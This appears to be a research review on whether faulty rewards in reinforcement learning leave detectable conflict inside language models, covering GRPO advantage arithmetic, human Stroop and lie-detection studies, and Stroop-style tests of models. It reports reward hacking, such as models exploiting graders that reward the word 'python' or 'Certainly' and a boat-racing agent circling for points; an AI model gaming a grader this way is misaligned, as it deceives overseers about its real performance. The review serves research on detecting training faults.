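# Detecting internal conflict caused by faulty rewards in the training of language models

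## What would it mean for a wrong reward to leave a conflict inside a model?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. For each token, the network computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary, and a program uses these probabilities to draw one entry. Developers first train the network to predict a large body of existing text, then use reinforcement learning to improve it at particular kinds of work. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable.

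A grader's stored answer may be wrong even when the model can work out the right one. Training then rewards an answer that contradicts the model's own calculation. Psychologists use the term response conflict for the simultaneous activation of incompatible responses in a person. The hypothesis here is that a faulty reward can cause something similar in a language model, and that engineers could measure it and trace it back to the fault. A conflict signal is anything measurable in a model's text, output probabilities or internal computations that someone proposes as a sign of such conflict. The analogy with people suggests what to look for, but it isn't evidence that these conflicts occur in models.

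### How reward changes a model

A training task consists of a prompt and a grader, as Barber and Denain explain in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people in the industry. The grader may compare the model's answer with a stored one, run software tests, or have another language model judge the answer against a list of criteria. One complete attempt at the task is called a rollout. The training program uses scored rollouts to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

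One widely used way of doing this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath project in 2024. The program draws a group of rollouts for the same problem, grades each one, and computes for each an "advantage":

advantage = (reward of this rollout − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Each rollout gets a number called its advantage, which is positive if its reward is above its group's average and negative if it is below. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) factors each rollout's contribution to the model's update into this advantage and a direction, which is the change in weights that would make exactly that text more probable. The advantage determines how far the weights move along that direction and whether they move forwards or backwards.

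*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with right-or-wrong grading, a rollout's advantage depends only on whether it passed and on how many rollouts in its group passed and failed. The rollout's content and the model's confidence have no further effect. A lucky guess therefore gets the same advantage as a sound derivation, and an accepted answer that contradicts everything the model has just worked out gets the same advantage as one that follows from it. The update rule has no term that registers a disagreement between the model's knowledge and the reward, so anyone who wants to find such a disagreement has to look elsewhere.

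### Three ways for a reward to be faulty

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key. For example, the answer to a geometry problem might be 24 while the key lists 48. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates graders' errors into false positives, where the grader accepts a wrong answer, and false negatives, where it rejects a right one. A wrong key causes both, because the grader rejects 24 and rewards 48.

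A broken task is one whose grader or instructions prevent correct work from succeeding. OpenAI found many in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming problems taken from real software projects. It audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests, including tests that reject working solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that roughly 30% of the tasks in another collection, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken. Both collections are benchmarks, which measure models, so the figures are not error rates for training data. But Barber and Denain describe training tasks built to the same pattern, and one of their interviewees complained of a large number of useless, buggy imitation websites on the market.

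A reward can also measure the wrong thing even when all the facts and tests it relies on are correct. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. The company's models had begun to use goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors, and it found that a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" style scored answers with those words higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an older case that doesn't involve language. A program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the race. Earning a high reward by means the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

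The conflict hypothesis fits some of these cases better than others, because it requires the model to have evidence against the response being rewarded. A wrong answer key for a problem the model can solve meets that condition. A broken programming task may meet it, if the model can tell that the code that passes is not what the instructions asked for. The goblin metaphors probably do not meet it, because nothing a model has learned about the world makes them incorrect, so even a perfect detector of conflict would presumably have missed them.

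Whether wrong rewards do enough damage to be worth finding seems to depend on the kind of error. Earlier studies flipped rewards at random and mostly concluded that errors slow training but have little effect on the final result. Egashira and colleagues instead planted consistent errors while training small models to add and subtract decimals. False negatives only delayed learning, but false positives could be much worse. When the grader accepted any output containing the word "python", one model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its real accuracy fell to nearly zero. When the grader accepted any output containing "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy rose but levelled off too low.

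A wrong answer key is consistent in this sense, but it rewards 48 on only one problem, while "Python" was rewarded on every problem. To get that reward reliably, the model has to learn something about this particular problem, and the easiest thing to learn may be the association between its wording and 48.

### The update, worked through

Suppose the training program draws eight rollouts for the geometry problem. Seven end in 24, and one ends in 48 because it doesn't halve the product of base and height. The grader follows its key and gives that rollout a reward of 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331, so the rollout with 48 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331, or about +2.65. Each correct rollout gets (0 − 0.125) ÷ 0.331, or about −0.38.

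The exact values depend on how an implementation computes the group's standard deviation, which *OR Else* (2026) notes can vary. Using the sample standard deviation gives +2.47 and −0.35. Either way, there is one strong push towards 48 and seven weak pushes away from 24. Wang and colleagues give a general formula, √(failures ÷ passes) for each rollout that passes and −√(passes ÷ failures) for each that fails. The rest of the course follows from this formula.

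| Rollouts ending in 48, out of 8 | Advantage of each 48 | Advantage of each 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The top row matters most at the start. If no rollout ends in 48, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on this problem. Many training runs also add a KL penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. *ExTra* (2026) includes a short proof that only this penalty has any effect when the rewards in a group are equal.

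So a wrong key has no effect until the model produces the wrong answer it lists. If each rollout has a 1% chance of ending in 48, a group of 16 contains at least one 48 with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The training program would have to visit the problem six or seven times, on average, before the key had any effect. Wang and colleagues put the chance of blindly guessing a whole-number answer between −100 and 100 at 0.5%, which lowers the probability for a group of 16 to about 8%. Key errors that coincide with a natural slip, like the forgotten half, should therefore be much easier to learn than arbitrary misprints.

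Once 48 has turned up, each update makes it slightly more likely to appear in the next group, where it is rewarded again. By the time seven rollouts in eight end in 48, the update pushes hardest against the one that still gets the right answer.

Two features of this arithmetic bear on the hypothesis. One is that the advantage applies to every token in a rollout. A rollout that correctly derives 24 and then writes 48 on its last line earns the full +2.65, and the update makes the correct derivation more probable along with the wrong conclusion. Training can thus reward a model for containing both answers. (A real case with these same two numbers appears in the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for its model Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026.)

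A wrong answer key can also make a problem look hard. According to Barber and Denain, several of the people they interviewed wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts, partly because a task with no passes may be impossible. Our geometry problem, with a pass rate of 1%, would show at least one "success" about 47% of the time in 64 rollouts and about 72% in 128. The pass rate alone would give nobody a reason to check the key.

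### Three claims to test

"The model is conflicted" is too loose to test as it stands. It contains three claims, and each can be true or false on its own:

1. After training on the faulty reward, the model still holds the right answer or can still work it out.
2. When the model responds to the problem, the right answer and the rewarded answer are both active and favour different outputs.
3. This competition leaves a trace that ordinary difficulty does not.

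A model could keep the right answer without that answer competing with the wrong one. It might derive 24 when the problem is rephrased but produce 48 from memory when given the familiar wording. Competition could also occur without leaving a distinctive trace, because a model working on a hard problem with a correct answer key may also waver between two answers, both of which may be wrong.

The claim about a distinctive trace is the one an engineer needs, and it looks the hardest to establish. Developers choose tasks that their models usually fail, so a training set contains many problems that are hard but correctly rewarded. Anthropic found an internal signal related to frustration in some of Claude Opus 4.6's conflicted episodes, but also when the model was merely stuck on a difficult integral. A detector built on that signal would flag many problems whose rewards are correct.

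Enough training might also leave no conflict. Early on, 48 is a rare slip and 24 dominates. If the problem recurs often enough, the model may learn to go straight from its wording to 48 without calculating, much as practice can make a response automatic in people. Then 24 never becomes active, so nothing competes with 48. Or, if several answer keys share the same error, the model may learn a wrong rule, such as a formula for the area of a triangle that omits the half. Its own calculation then gives 48, and it no longer has a right answer that conflicts with it. In either case, conflict would occur partway through learning and be strongest somewhere in the middle rows of the table.

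Training may not get that far. When all eight rollouts end in 48, the advantages drop to zero, and the reward stops reducing whatever tendency to answer 24 remains. A KL penalty, if there is one, keeps pulling the model towards the older model, which favoured 24. How much of the tendency survives is an empirical question. But the absence of a conflict signal could never rule out a wrong key, because the model might have learned that key thoroughly.

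### Where to look for a trace

The easiest place to look for a conflict is the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the text it produces while working towards an answer. Anyone can read it, but it may not mention everything that influences the answer. Whoever runs the model can get its output probabilities almost as easily, and can check how much probability it gives to 24 and to 48 at the point where it must write one of them.

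Other methods examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes each piece of text. Activations carry information that may never appear in the model's output. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so probes are better suited to testing whether the right answer survives in the model than whether it competes with the wrong one.

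With sparse autoencoders, researchers need to know less in advance about what to look for. They train a second network to rebuild the activations from a small number of active components. Each component, or feature, is a direction in activation space that tends to correspond to one recognisable concept. The frustration signal in Claude Opus 4.6 was one such feature. Its label is a human judgement about when the feature is active, and does not prove that the model feels anything. An attribution graph estimates which features contributed to a particular output, and through which intermediate steps. In the geometry problem, it might show whether 48 came from the calculation or directly from the wording of the question, which is close to what researchers would need to know to test the claim about competition.

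### An earlier proposal to flag conflict

By early 2021, before any of this evidence existed, Steven Byrnes had proposed a circuit that would detect when an artificial general intelligence was "conflicted", in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*. The proposal was for a hypothetical system modeled on the human brain, which would assemble its plans from many small pieces and store a predicted reward for each piece in a separate component. The system is conflicted when one plan combines a piece that predicts very high reward with a piece that predicts very negative reward. Byrnes's example is the trolley problem, where killing one person would save several. The plan to do so contains both "I will save lives", which has a high predicted reward, and "I will directly cause a death", which has a low one. A monitor that could see the stored predictions could flag the conflict.

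Byrnes suggested two uses. The designers could make a plan only as attractive as its least attractive part, so any part can rule the plan out. Or they could pause the system, suppress one side of the conflict to see what thought results, rewind, suppress the other side, and then reinforce whichever thought they prefer.

The second suggestion comes close to using conflict to repair training, but it differs from the present hypothesis in what is supposed to conflict. In the trolley case, the two pieces are logically compatible and only their predicted rewards clash, whereas in the geometry problem the answers contradict each other. The geometry problem is closer to what Byrnes calls confusion, where two strongly held models of the world predict X and not-X, although 48 may be just a response that training has rewarded rather than a prediction about the world.

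Byrnes wanted to flag conflict to stop a powerful system from acting on an idea that some of its values opposed, whether or not the reward that shaped those values was wrong. Under the newer hypothesis, the conflict is instead a clue to an error in the training data.

Byrnes's monitor had something definite to read, but a language model trained with GRPO has no separate store of reward predictions, because GRPO drops the network that older algorithms used to estimate future reward. Any conflict has to be inferred from text, probabilities and activations, so Byrnes's expectation that detection would be "straightforward" is hard to carry over. Byrnes offered no experiment and called much of the post "half-baked speculation", but did point out that any such detector needs a well-chosen threshold. If it flags conflict too readily, the system can do nothing, and if it flags conflict too rarely,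 it misses the cases that matter.

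## How is response conflict measured in people, and what does practice do to it?

Psychologists have measured response conflict since the 1930s, mostly by timing people. They show people items in which one feature indicates the right response and another indicates a wrong one, and measure how much longer people take to respond to these than to items whose features don't conflict.

The best-known measure of response conflict is the Stroop task, which John Ridley Stroop published in 1935. A person sees a colour word and names the colour of its ink. If the word RED appears in green, the right response is "green", but most adults read so automatically that "red" comes to mind as well. MacLeod and MacDonald, in *Interdimensional interference in the Stroop effect*, put the usual delay, compared with a neutral item such as a row of coloured Xs, at 100 milliseconds or more. When the word and the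 ink agree, people are faster than on neutral items, but only by about 20 milliseconds or less. When people read the word instead of naming the ink, a mismatched colour barely slows them.

*Individual differences in response conflict adaptations* groups the Stroop task with two similar tasks, the flanker task and the Simon task. In the flanker task, a person responds to the middle letter in a row of five, perhaps by pressing one button for S and another for H. People are slower and make more mistakes on SSHSS than on HHHHH, because the outer letters in SSHSS are assigned to the other button. In the Simon task, the conflict comes from position. *Training on integrated versus separated Stroop tasks* (MacLeod, 1998) describes a 1973 version in which people pressed a left or right key according to the pitch of a tone. They were 60 milliseconds faster when the tone reached the ear on the same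 side as the correct key.

### Putting a number on conflict

A delay shows that something interfered with the response, but not that two responses were active at once. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) propose that one part of the brain monitors how strongly incompatible responses are active together and triggers more control when this conflict is high. They suggest that this part is the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe.

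To calculate conflict, they used small neural networks in which each possible response has a unit with an activity level. Units for incompatible responses inhibit each other through a connection with a negative weight. The formula is one that John Hopfield had introduced in 1982 for the "energy" of a network:

conflict = −Σ aᵢ aⱼ wᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the activities of two units, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them, and the sum runs over the pairs of units. Suppose two responses inhibit each other with a weight of −1. If both have an activity of 0.5, the conflict is −(0.5 × 0.5 × −1), or 0.25. If one has 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.09, and if either is inactive it is zero. (Hopfield's sum counts each pair in both directions, which doubles these values but doesn't affect the comparison.)

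Botvinick and colleagues chose this formula because it meets criteria that the psychologist Berlyne set out around 1960. Conflict should increase with the number of competing responses and with their activity, and it should be greatest when they are equally active. But a product combines the strength of the responses with their balance. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* points out that two responses at 0.3 each give 0.09, the same value as 0.9 and 0.1, although the first pair is perfectly balanced and one response dominates the second. Berlyne's own measure multiplies the average activity by the entropy, which is higher the more evenly the activity is spread. It gives 0.30 for the balanced pair and about 0.23 for the other. Botvinick and colleagues avoided this measure because it required converting activities into probabilities. A language model already produces probabilities,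 so that reason doesn't apply to it.

In the networks, two responses are "incompatible" if whoever builds the network joins them with a negative connection. *Reclaiming the Stroop Effect Back From Control to Input-Driven Attention and Perception* argues that the term is otherwise ambiguous, because it could cover only responses that contradict each other logically or any set of alternatives. If someone applied the formula to a language model's output probabilities and treated every pair of tokens as incompatible, a split between "begin" and "start" would score as high as the same split between 24 and 48.

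In the simulations, conflict also arose in a range of situations. Botvinick and colleagues added a conflict-measuring unit to three networks from earlier work without changing their settings. In a network for the Stroop task, conflict was highest when the word and the ink disagreed. In a network for the flanker task, which made occasional errors because of random noise, conflict was higher and lasted longer on errors than on correct trials. The third network completed words from their first two letters. Given FI, it partly activated FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE, and conflict rose well above the level for a complete word, although all of those completions were acceptable. So by this measure, several responses of similar strength are enough for conflict, even if none of them is wrong.

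### Signals in the brain

Electrodes on the scalp pick up conflict-related activity within a fraction of a second. *The hypothetical cost-conflict monitor* (Zendehrouh, Gharibzadeh and Towhidkhah, 2014) lists several signals linked to performance monitoring. The N2, or N200, is a dip in voltage roughly 200 milliseconds after an item appears, usually before the person responds. The error-related negativity is a dip that accompanies a mistake. It begins at about the time the muscles start to move and peaks 100 to 150 milliseconds later. Another dip, the feedback-related negativity, follows feedback that a response was wrong or earned nothing. Researchers also measure midfrontal theta, a rhythm of four to eight cycles per second over the front and middle of the head, which strengthens before the response on conflict trials and again after bad feedback.

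The error-related negativity seems the most relevant to faulty rewards, because it doesn't depend on feedback. Botvinick and colleagues propose that a hurried person presses the wrong button before fully analysing the letters. The analysis continues and activates the right response while the wrong one is still under way. Gehring and Fencsik tested this in 1999 by recording muscle activity in both hands during a flanker task. When people corrected a mistake, the two responses typically overlapped, and the negativity coincided with the overlap. A wrong grader could change the feedback a person gets, but the negativity would occur before that feedback could affect it.

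The conflict is also short-lived. In another experiment that Botvinick and colleagues cite, people had to wait two seconds before responding, and their errors produced no such signal, presumably because the competition was over by the time they moved. Partial and complete responses also don't always overlap. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* notes that they never overlapped in a dataset used in one attempt to model the signal, and argues that this made the dataset a poor test of the theory.

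After a conflict, people tend to become more careful. *The Role of Subjective Experiences in Conflict Tasks*, a 2021 review, describes a proposed mechanism in which the cingulate signals to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the side of the frontal lobe, and that region then favours the relevant feature on the next trial. Consistent with this, people slow down and become more accurate after errors, and Stroop interference is larger on the first one or two trials of a block than later in it. Interference is also smaller when mismatched items are common than when they are rare, as if frequent conflict kept control high.

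### Conflict, or just a hard trial?

Researchers still dispute whether the cingulate responds to conflict itself. Conflict trials take longer than easy ones, people make more mistakes on them, and in many experiments they come up less often. A region that is active for as long as a person is working on a trial would therefore also look more active on conflict trials, and so would one that tracked surprise or the likelihood of an error. The 2021 review mentions time on task and error likelihood as explanations that are still possible.

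Time on task or surprise could also explain some of the evidence for the conflict account. Botvinick and colleagues predicted that mismatched Stroop items would activate the cingulate more when they were rare, because people would then have relaxed their control. Carter and colleagues found this pattern with a brain scanner in 2000. But people also respond more slowly to rare mismatches and presumably expect them less, so both alternatives predict the same result.

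MacLeod and MacDonald raised a different problem, which is that in the studies that allowed the comparison, the cingulate was also more active for matching items, such as RED in red ink, than for neutral ones. The word and the ink of a matching item call for the same response, so there should be no response conflict. They conclude that the cingulate may instead keep attention on naming the colour. But matching items could still cause conflict, because people have to settle which of the two features to respond to. Matching items don't clearly fit the time-on-task account either, because people usually respond to them faster than to neutral items.

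In the experiment with a two-second wait, people still made errors but the error-related negativity did not appear, which is evidence against the idea that it only registers that a response was wrong. Botvinick and colleagues treat conflict as one of several events that activate the cingulate and show a need to adjust attention. This is easier to defend than the claim that the cingulate responds to conflict alone, but it makes the signal less useful for finding a particular cause, because high activity would show that something about the trial needed attention without showing whether two answers were competing.

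### Does conflict make a reward worth less?

If conflict is unpleasant, it might reduce the effect of a reward that follows it. A person rewarded for a wrong answer would then learn it less readily. *Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning*, a 2019 review, cites an experiment by Cavanagh and colleagues (2014) as evidence of such a reduction.

Cavanagh and colleagues had 83 adults do a Simon task in which they pressed a left button for yellow shapes and a right button for blue ones. Each shape could appear on either side of the screen, and a correct response sometimes earned a point. Two of the shapes, B and C, each earned a point half the time. B earned points only when it appeared on the same side as the correct hand, and C only when it appeared on the opposite side, which created response conflict. Afterwards, people chose which shape of a pair had been more rewarding.

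If conflict makes rewards less valuable, people should choose B over C. But whenever B failed to earn a point, it had just caused a conflict, so people should avoid B if conflict makes disappointments worse. The two effects could cancel out, and on average the group had no preference between B and C. The conflict was mild, adding 12 milliseconds to an average response time of 574 milliseconds. People could tell good shapes from bad, because in 95% of cases they chose a shape that always earned a point over one that earned a point 20% of the time.

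The argument that conflict makes rewards less valuable rests on differences between people. Those with stronger theta activity after B's rewards were more likely to prefer B (a correlation of 0.31), whereas theta after C's rewards had no reliable link with preference (−0.15). In a second experiment, 27 people took a placebo on one day and, on another, a low dose of cabergoline, which the researchers expected to weaken learning from reward. Their choices shifted towards C on the drug, although neither session on its own produced a reliable preference. The review describes participants as preferring the stimuli whose rewards came without conflict, which is a stronger claim than the group result supports. The experiments suggest that conflict can change the effect of an outcome, in a direction that depends on the person.

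Reward can also change how people handle conflict. *Motivated decision making strategies* summarises a study in which one group sometimes earned more for correct responses to words that triggered conflicting actions. The group got better at handling such words, including new ones, and responded more cautiously after detecting a conflict. The gains were much larger for words on which they had already earned a reward.

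GRPO has no such discount, so conflict could slow a model's learning of a wrong answer only by making that answer appear less often.

### Answering against one's own knowledge

In the Stroop task, the unwanted response is a habit rather than a belief about the ink's colour. Lying is closer to the geometry problem, because a person knows one answer but has to give another. The usual laboratory test of lying is the Sheffield lie test, in which people answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether they drank water that day, and a colour on the screen shows whether to answer truthfully or lie.

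Suchotzki, Verschuere and colleagues, in *Lying Takes Time*, combined 114 computerised experiments with a total of 3,307 participants. After a correction for publication bias, lies were slower than truths by about 1.05 standard deviations, a large effect for psychology, though its size varied a great deal between studies. Two older meta-analyses of people speaking in interviews found differences of only 0.02 and 0.13. Suchotzki and colleagues attribute these small differences to how the interviews were measured: researchers often used stopwatches, nobody told the speakers to hurry, and each interview gave few responses to average. They cite a suggested minimum of about 20 timed responses for lies and 20 for truths. Even in the laboratory, people can use countermeasures to disguise the difference.

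Competition with the truth accounts for only part of the extra time people take to lie. A liar may have to recall the truth, hold it back, switch between honest and dishonest answers and invent something plausible. Williams, Bott and colleagues (2013), in *Telling Lies*, asked people to name the colour of a square or claim it was another colour. Lying added more time when people had two or three possible lies to choose from than when they had only one, so some of the delay must come from choosing the lie. *Can You Catch a Liar?* reports a smaller overall delay, with lies taking 548 milliseconds and truths 522, and almost all of it came from denying true statements. When the statement was false, lying about it took no longer than answering honestly. That pattern fits interference from the truth better than a general difficulty with lying.

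A wrong answer key dictates a single false answer, so a model that has learned the key wouldn't need to choose among lies. The comparison with lying is still loose, because people in these experiments lie knowingly and are told when to do it. A model trained on a reward gets no such instruction, and it could write 48 without intending to deceive. The experiments show that known answers can interfere with required ones in people, but not that they do in models.

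### What practice changes

*Learning to Lie* (Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues, 2012) tested whether practice can make lying effortless. In the study, 42 students took a Sheffield lie test with three phases. Before and after training, everyone lied on half the questions. During training, one group lied on 75%, one on 50% and one on 25%.

The researchers changed these proportions only in the half of the questions used for training. The group that lied most, for example, answered all of these with lies during the training phase. The other questions called for equal numbers of truths and lies throughout, so they show whether the effect of practice carried over. The table shows how much longer a lie took than a truth, in milliseconds.

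| Share of lies in training | Other questions, before | Other questions, during | Other questions, after | Trained questions, before | Trained questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 222 | 53 | 180 | 111 | 24 |
| 50% | 148 | 145 | 171 | 226 | 131 |
| 25% | 163 | 239 | 127 | 189 | 269 |

While people were lying often, lying became easier even on questions they hadn't practised lying about, and the extra time it took fell from 222 to 53 milliseconds. It rose most of the way back as soon as the proportions of lies and truthful answers returned to normal. Afterwards, the groups still differed only on the trained questions. That lasting difference is suggestive at best, because the study had so few people, the frequent liars already took the least extra time to lie on those questions before training, and the test for a change between the phases did not reach significance.

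Earlier experiments had concluded that practice doesn't reduce the extra difficulty of lying. Van Bockstaele and colleagues point out that participants also practised telling the truth, which may have cancelled the effect of practising lying. *Assessing the impact of previous experience on lie effects* describes a continuing debate, and *Cortical oscillations and event‐related brain potentials during the preparation and execution*, from 2024, reports that lies stayed slower than truthful answers throughout an experiment, with no systematic change.

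Stroop interference also shrinks with practice, though it is hard to eliminate. MacLeod had six students name the ink colours of words for ten days, 288 items a day. Interference dropped from 167 milliseconds on the first day to 86 on the fourth and 56 on the tenth, when it was still reliably present despite daily encouragement to go faster. Mismatched ink colours disturbed the students' reading no more at the end than at the beginning.

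A newly learned response can overtake an older one when the older one has had less of a head start. *On the Control of Automatic Processes* (Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland, 1990) describes an experiment that MacLeod and Dunbar published in 1988. They taught people colour names for four unfamiliar shapes, such as "red" for one and "blue" for another, then printed the shapes in conflicting colours and asked people to name either the shape or the ink colour.

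After one day of practice, the ink color interfered with naming the shape, but the shape had no effect on naming the ink color. After five days, each interfered with the other. After 20 days, and 2,520 practice trials for each shape, the shape interfered strongly with naming the ink color, while the ink color interfered little or not at all with naming the shape. With enough practice, arbitrary shape names could disrupt color naming, a skill people had used since childhood.

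Cohen and colleagues explain this by the relative strength of two pathways, each running from the item to a response. Practice gradually strengthens a pathway, and a stronger pathway interferes more with a weaker one. Speed alone can't account for the results, because in another experiment people saw a colour up to 400 milliseconds before a conflicting word, and it still didn't slow their reading. In Cohen and colleagues' network, each round of practice changes the connections in proportion to the remaining error. Learning therefore slows as performance improves, and a little error always remains.

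With practice, brain activity can fade more completely than the delay does. Naming a verb to go with a noun, such as a use for an object, normally activates the anterior cingulate. Botvinick and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Raichle and colleagues in which people did this several times with the same list of nouns. Once they had rehearsed their responses, the scanner no longer detected the extra activity, but it returned when they were given a new list.

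### What this predicts for a language model

If a model's competing answers behaved like responses in people, conflict over the geometry problem would depend on how evenly matched the answers 24 and 48 were, so it would peak partway through training. Stroop interference may also peak partway through learning to read. *Stroop interference depends also on the level of automaticity* (2019) reports that researchers typically describe the interference as rising and then falling as reading skill grows, although age and schooling are hard to separate in those studies.

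The conflict formula gives the same curve when the two activities are the shares of rollouts ending in 24 and 48, again with a weight of −1. Conflict is then about 0.11 when one rollout in eight ends in 48, 0.25 when four do, and 0.11 again when seven do. With only these two answers, the product of the shares is also the variance of the rewards in the group, and GRPO already uses the square root of that variance, the standard deviation, to compute advantages. Final answers alone would therefore give an engineer no information beyond the pass rate. They wouldn't even show that the answers competed, because each rollout might have gone straight to one of them. Evidence of competition has to come from inside a single attempt, and probably from before its last line, since the experiment with a two-second wait suggests that a conflict can be over by the time the response comes out.

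The human findings also lead us to expect a large overlap between signals of conflict and signals of ordinary difficulty. Psychologists can attribute a delay to conflict because they design the test items and can compare a mismatched word with a neutral one that is otherwise almost the same. An engineer who sees a strong signal on one training problem has to infer its cause. A hard problem with a correct answer key could produce the same signal as a problem with a faulty key, and so could an easy problem with several acceptable answers. Stroop-like tests of models allow a comparison with neutral items only because their designers know in advance which items conflict.

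How quickly a conflict would fade is harder to predict, but it should depend on how much practice each answer gets. A model that is often trained on the wrong key, but seldom has to calculate a triangle's area elsewhere, might soon have little conflict left. If most of its other geometry problems have correct keys, training would keep strengthening the calculation that leads to 24, and the conflict could last much longer. The lying experiment hints that the change might also be specific to the trained question. A model that no longer showed conflict over the familiar wording could then show it again when asked for the area of the same triangle in different words.

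## Do language models show conflict when two answers compete?

Researchers can make two answers compete in a language model by giving it a prompt that contains a reason for each, without training it on a faulty reward.

### Stroop and flanker tests

In the broadest test, *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 models a text-only version of the Stroop task, in which a written label replaces the ink colour. On average, the models named the right colour for 92.6% of matching items and 55.5% of clashing ones. People doing the usual version scored 97.6% and 92.5%. In about 85% of their errors on clashing items, the models answered with the distracting word, whereas a merely confused model would presumably have named other colours too. In the nine models with at least 27 billion weights, the increase in errors on clashing items was not reliably larger than in people.

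Flanker results are harder to interpret. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) used strings such as BBCBB, in which the outer letters call for a different key from the middle one. It reports that models were nearly perfect on matching strings but about 40 to 60% accurate on clashing ones, where people score 93 to 96% and guessing between the two keys would give 50%. The outer letters may have interfered with the models' responses to the middle one, or the models may not have worked out which letter to respond to. High accuracy on matching strings doesn't distinguish these explanations, because any letter in those strings leads to the right key.

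Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can be tested with real ink colours. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 of them on 488 Stroop items, 324 flanker items and a large set of photographs with misleading labels or settings. Average accuracy fell from 85.2% on matching items to 56.7% on clashing ones. On harder versions, which combined several conflicts, it fell from 63.4% to 29.7%. Small models performed at chance on the harder versions of the classic tasks, but larger ones scored below chance on the clashing items. Guessing doesn't produce scores reliably below chance, so something in those items must have drawn the larger models to the wrong answer. The scores don't show whether the right answer was active at the same time.

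Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect accuracy as much as a conflict between two answers does. In *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) printed ten colour words in each of ten ink colours, producing 100 images, 90 of which had a word that didn't match its ink. On those 90, one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, named the ink correctly 60% of the time when the prompt only asked for the ink colour, and 31% when a longer prompt also told it to ignore the word. Across a wider set of wordings, accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%.

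Teker and colleagues' best evidence for interference comes from CLIP, an older model that matches images with captions. CLIP chose the right ink colour for about 20% of images when the colour word clashed with the ink, but for about 78% when scrambled letters replaced the word. It could therefore usually identify the ink colour, but a readable colour word interfered.

Models name ink colours less accurately when the list of clashing words is longer. Suketu Patel and colleagues showed models lists of coloured words, and PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test* gives the results for lists in which every word clashed with its ink colour. GPT-4o named 91% of the ink colours correctly with five words, 57% with ten and 15% with forty. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5, all since superseded, did similarly. Patel told Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic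 psychology test*, that accuracy was almost perfect when strings of Xs replaced the words, so length alone did not cause the errors. Patel also said that models tend to solve the task perfectly when they run code, and that more training data could probably help them handle longer lists.

### Does one clash prepare a model for the next?

People usually handle a clashing item better if the item before it also clashed. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Hu (2025) tested 13 models for the same effect. The models were shown images of two coloured words and asked for both ink colours in order. A word clashed if it named a different colour from its ink. For each of two layouts, 120 images had a matching word followed by a clashing one, and 360 had two clashing words. Twelve models gave the correct second colour a higher probability when the first word had also clashed. The thirteenth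 made no errors in any condition, so it had little room to improve.

Hu cautions that a clash between word and ink may simply make the task clearer. If the first word is RED in red ink, "red" is correct whether the task is to read the word or name the ink. If it is RED in blue ink, the model writes "blue", which is correct only for naming the ink. That answer could then serve as an example of the task when the model reaches the second word, without any part of the model monitoring conflict.

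Patel and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. According to their abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, models failed to increase control as interference rose. In lists that mixed matching and clashing words, accuracy on the clashing words fell to nearly zero. The two results can both be true, since an example that helps a model with the next word may help little over a list of forty.

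Hu also searched for the components responsible in InternVL 3.5 4B, using a method similar to a sparse autoencoder that breaks activations down into features. One group of features, in layers 24 and 25, was more active on a clashing second word when the first word had also clashed. When Hu set these features to zero, errors on clashing second words rose from 17.5% to 59.2% after a matching first word, and from 2.5% to 20.8% after a clashing one. Errors on matching second words hardly changed.

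The model evidently needs these features to name an ink colour that contradicts the word. But they are active in many other contexts and have no recognisable meaning. Without them, the model sometimes wrote "ink" instead of a colour. They may help it follow the instruction rather than register a conflict. If so, an engineer could learn little from their activity about whether two answers were competing.

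### Measures that can stand in for delay

None of these experiments could time the models the way psychologists time people. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, passes every token through the same layers. The computation per token grows with the length of the preceding text but not with disagreement between two answers. A delay can therefore appear only as extra tokens, or as a later layer at which the eventual answer becomes the leading candidate. In *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025) built a different kind of network, in which connections within a layer combine the effects of word and colour over time. That network answered faster when the word and colour matched.

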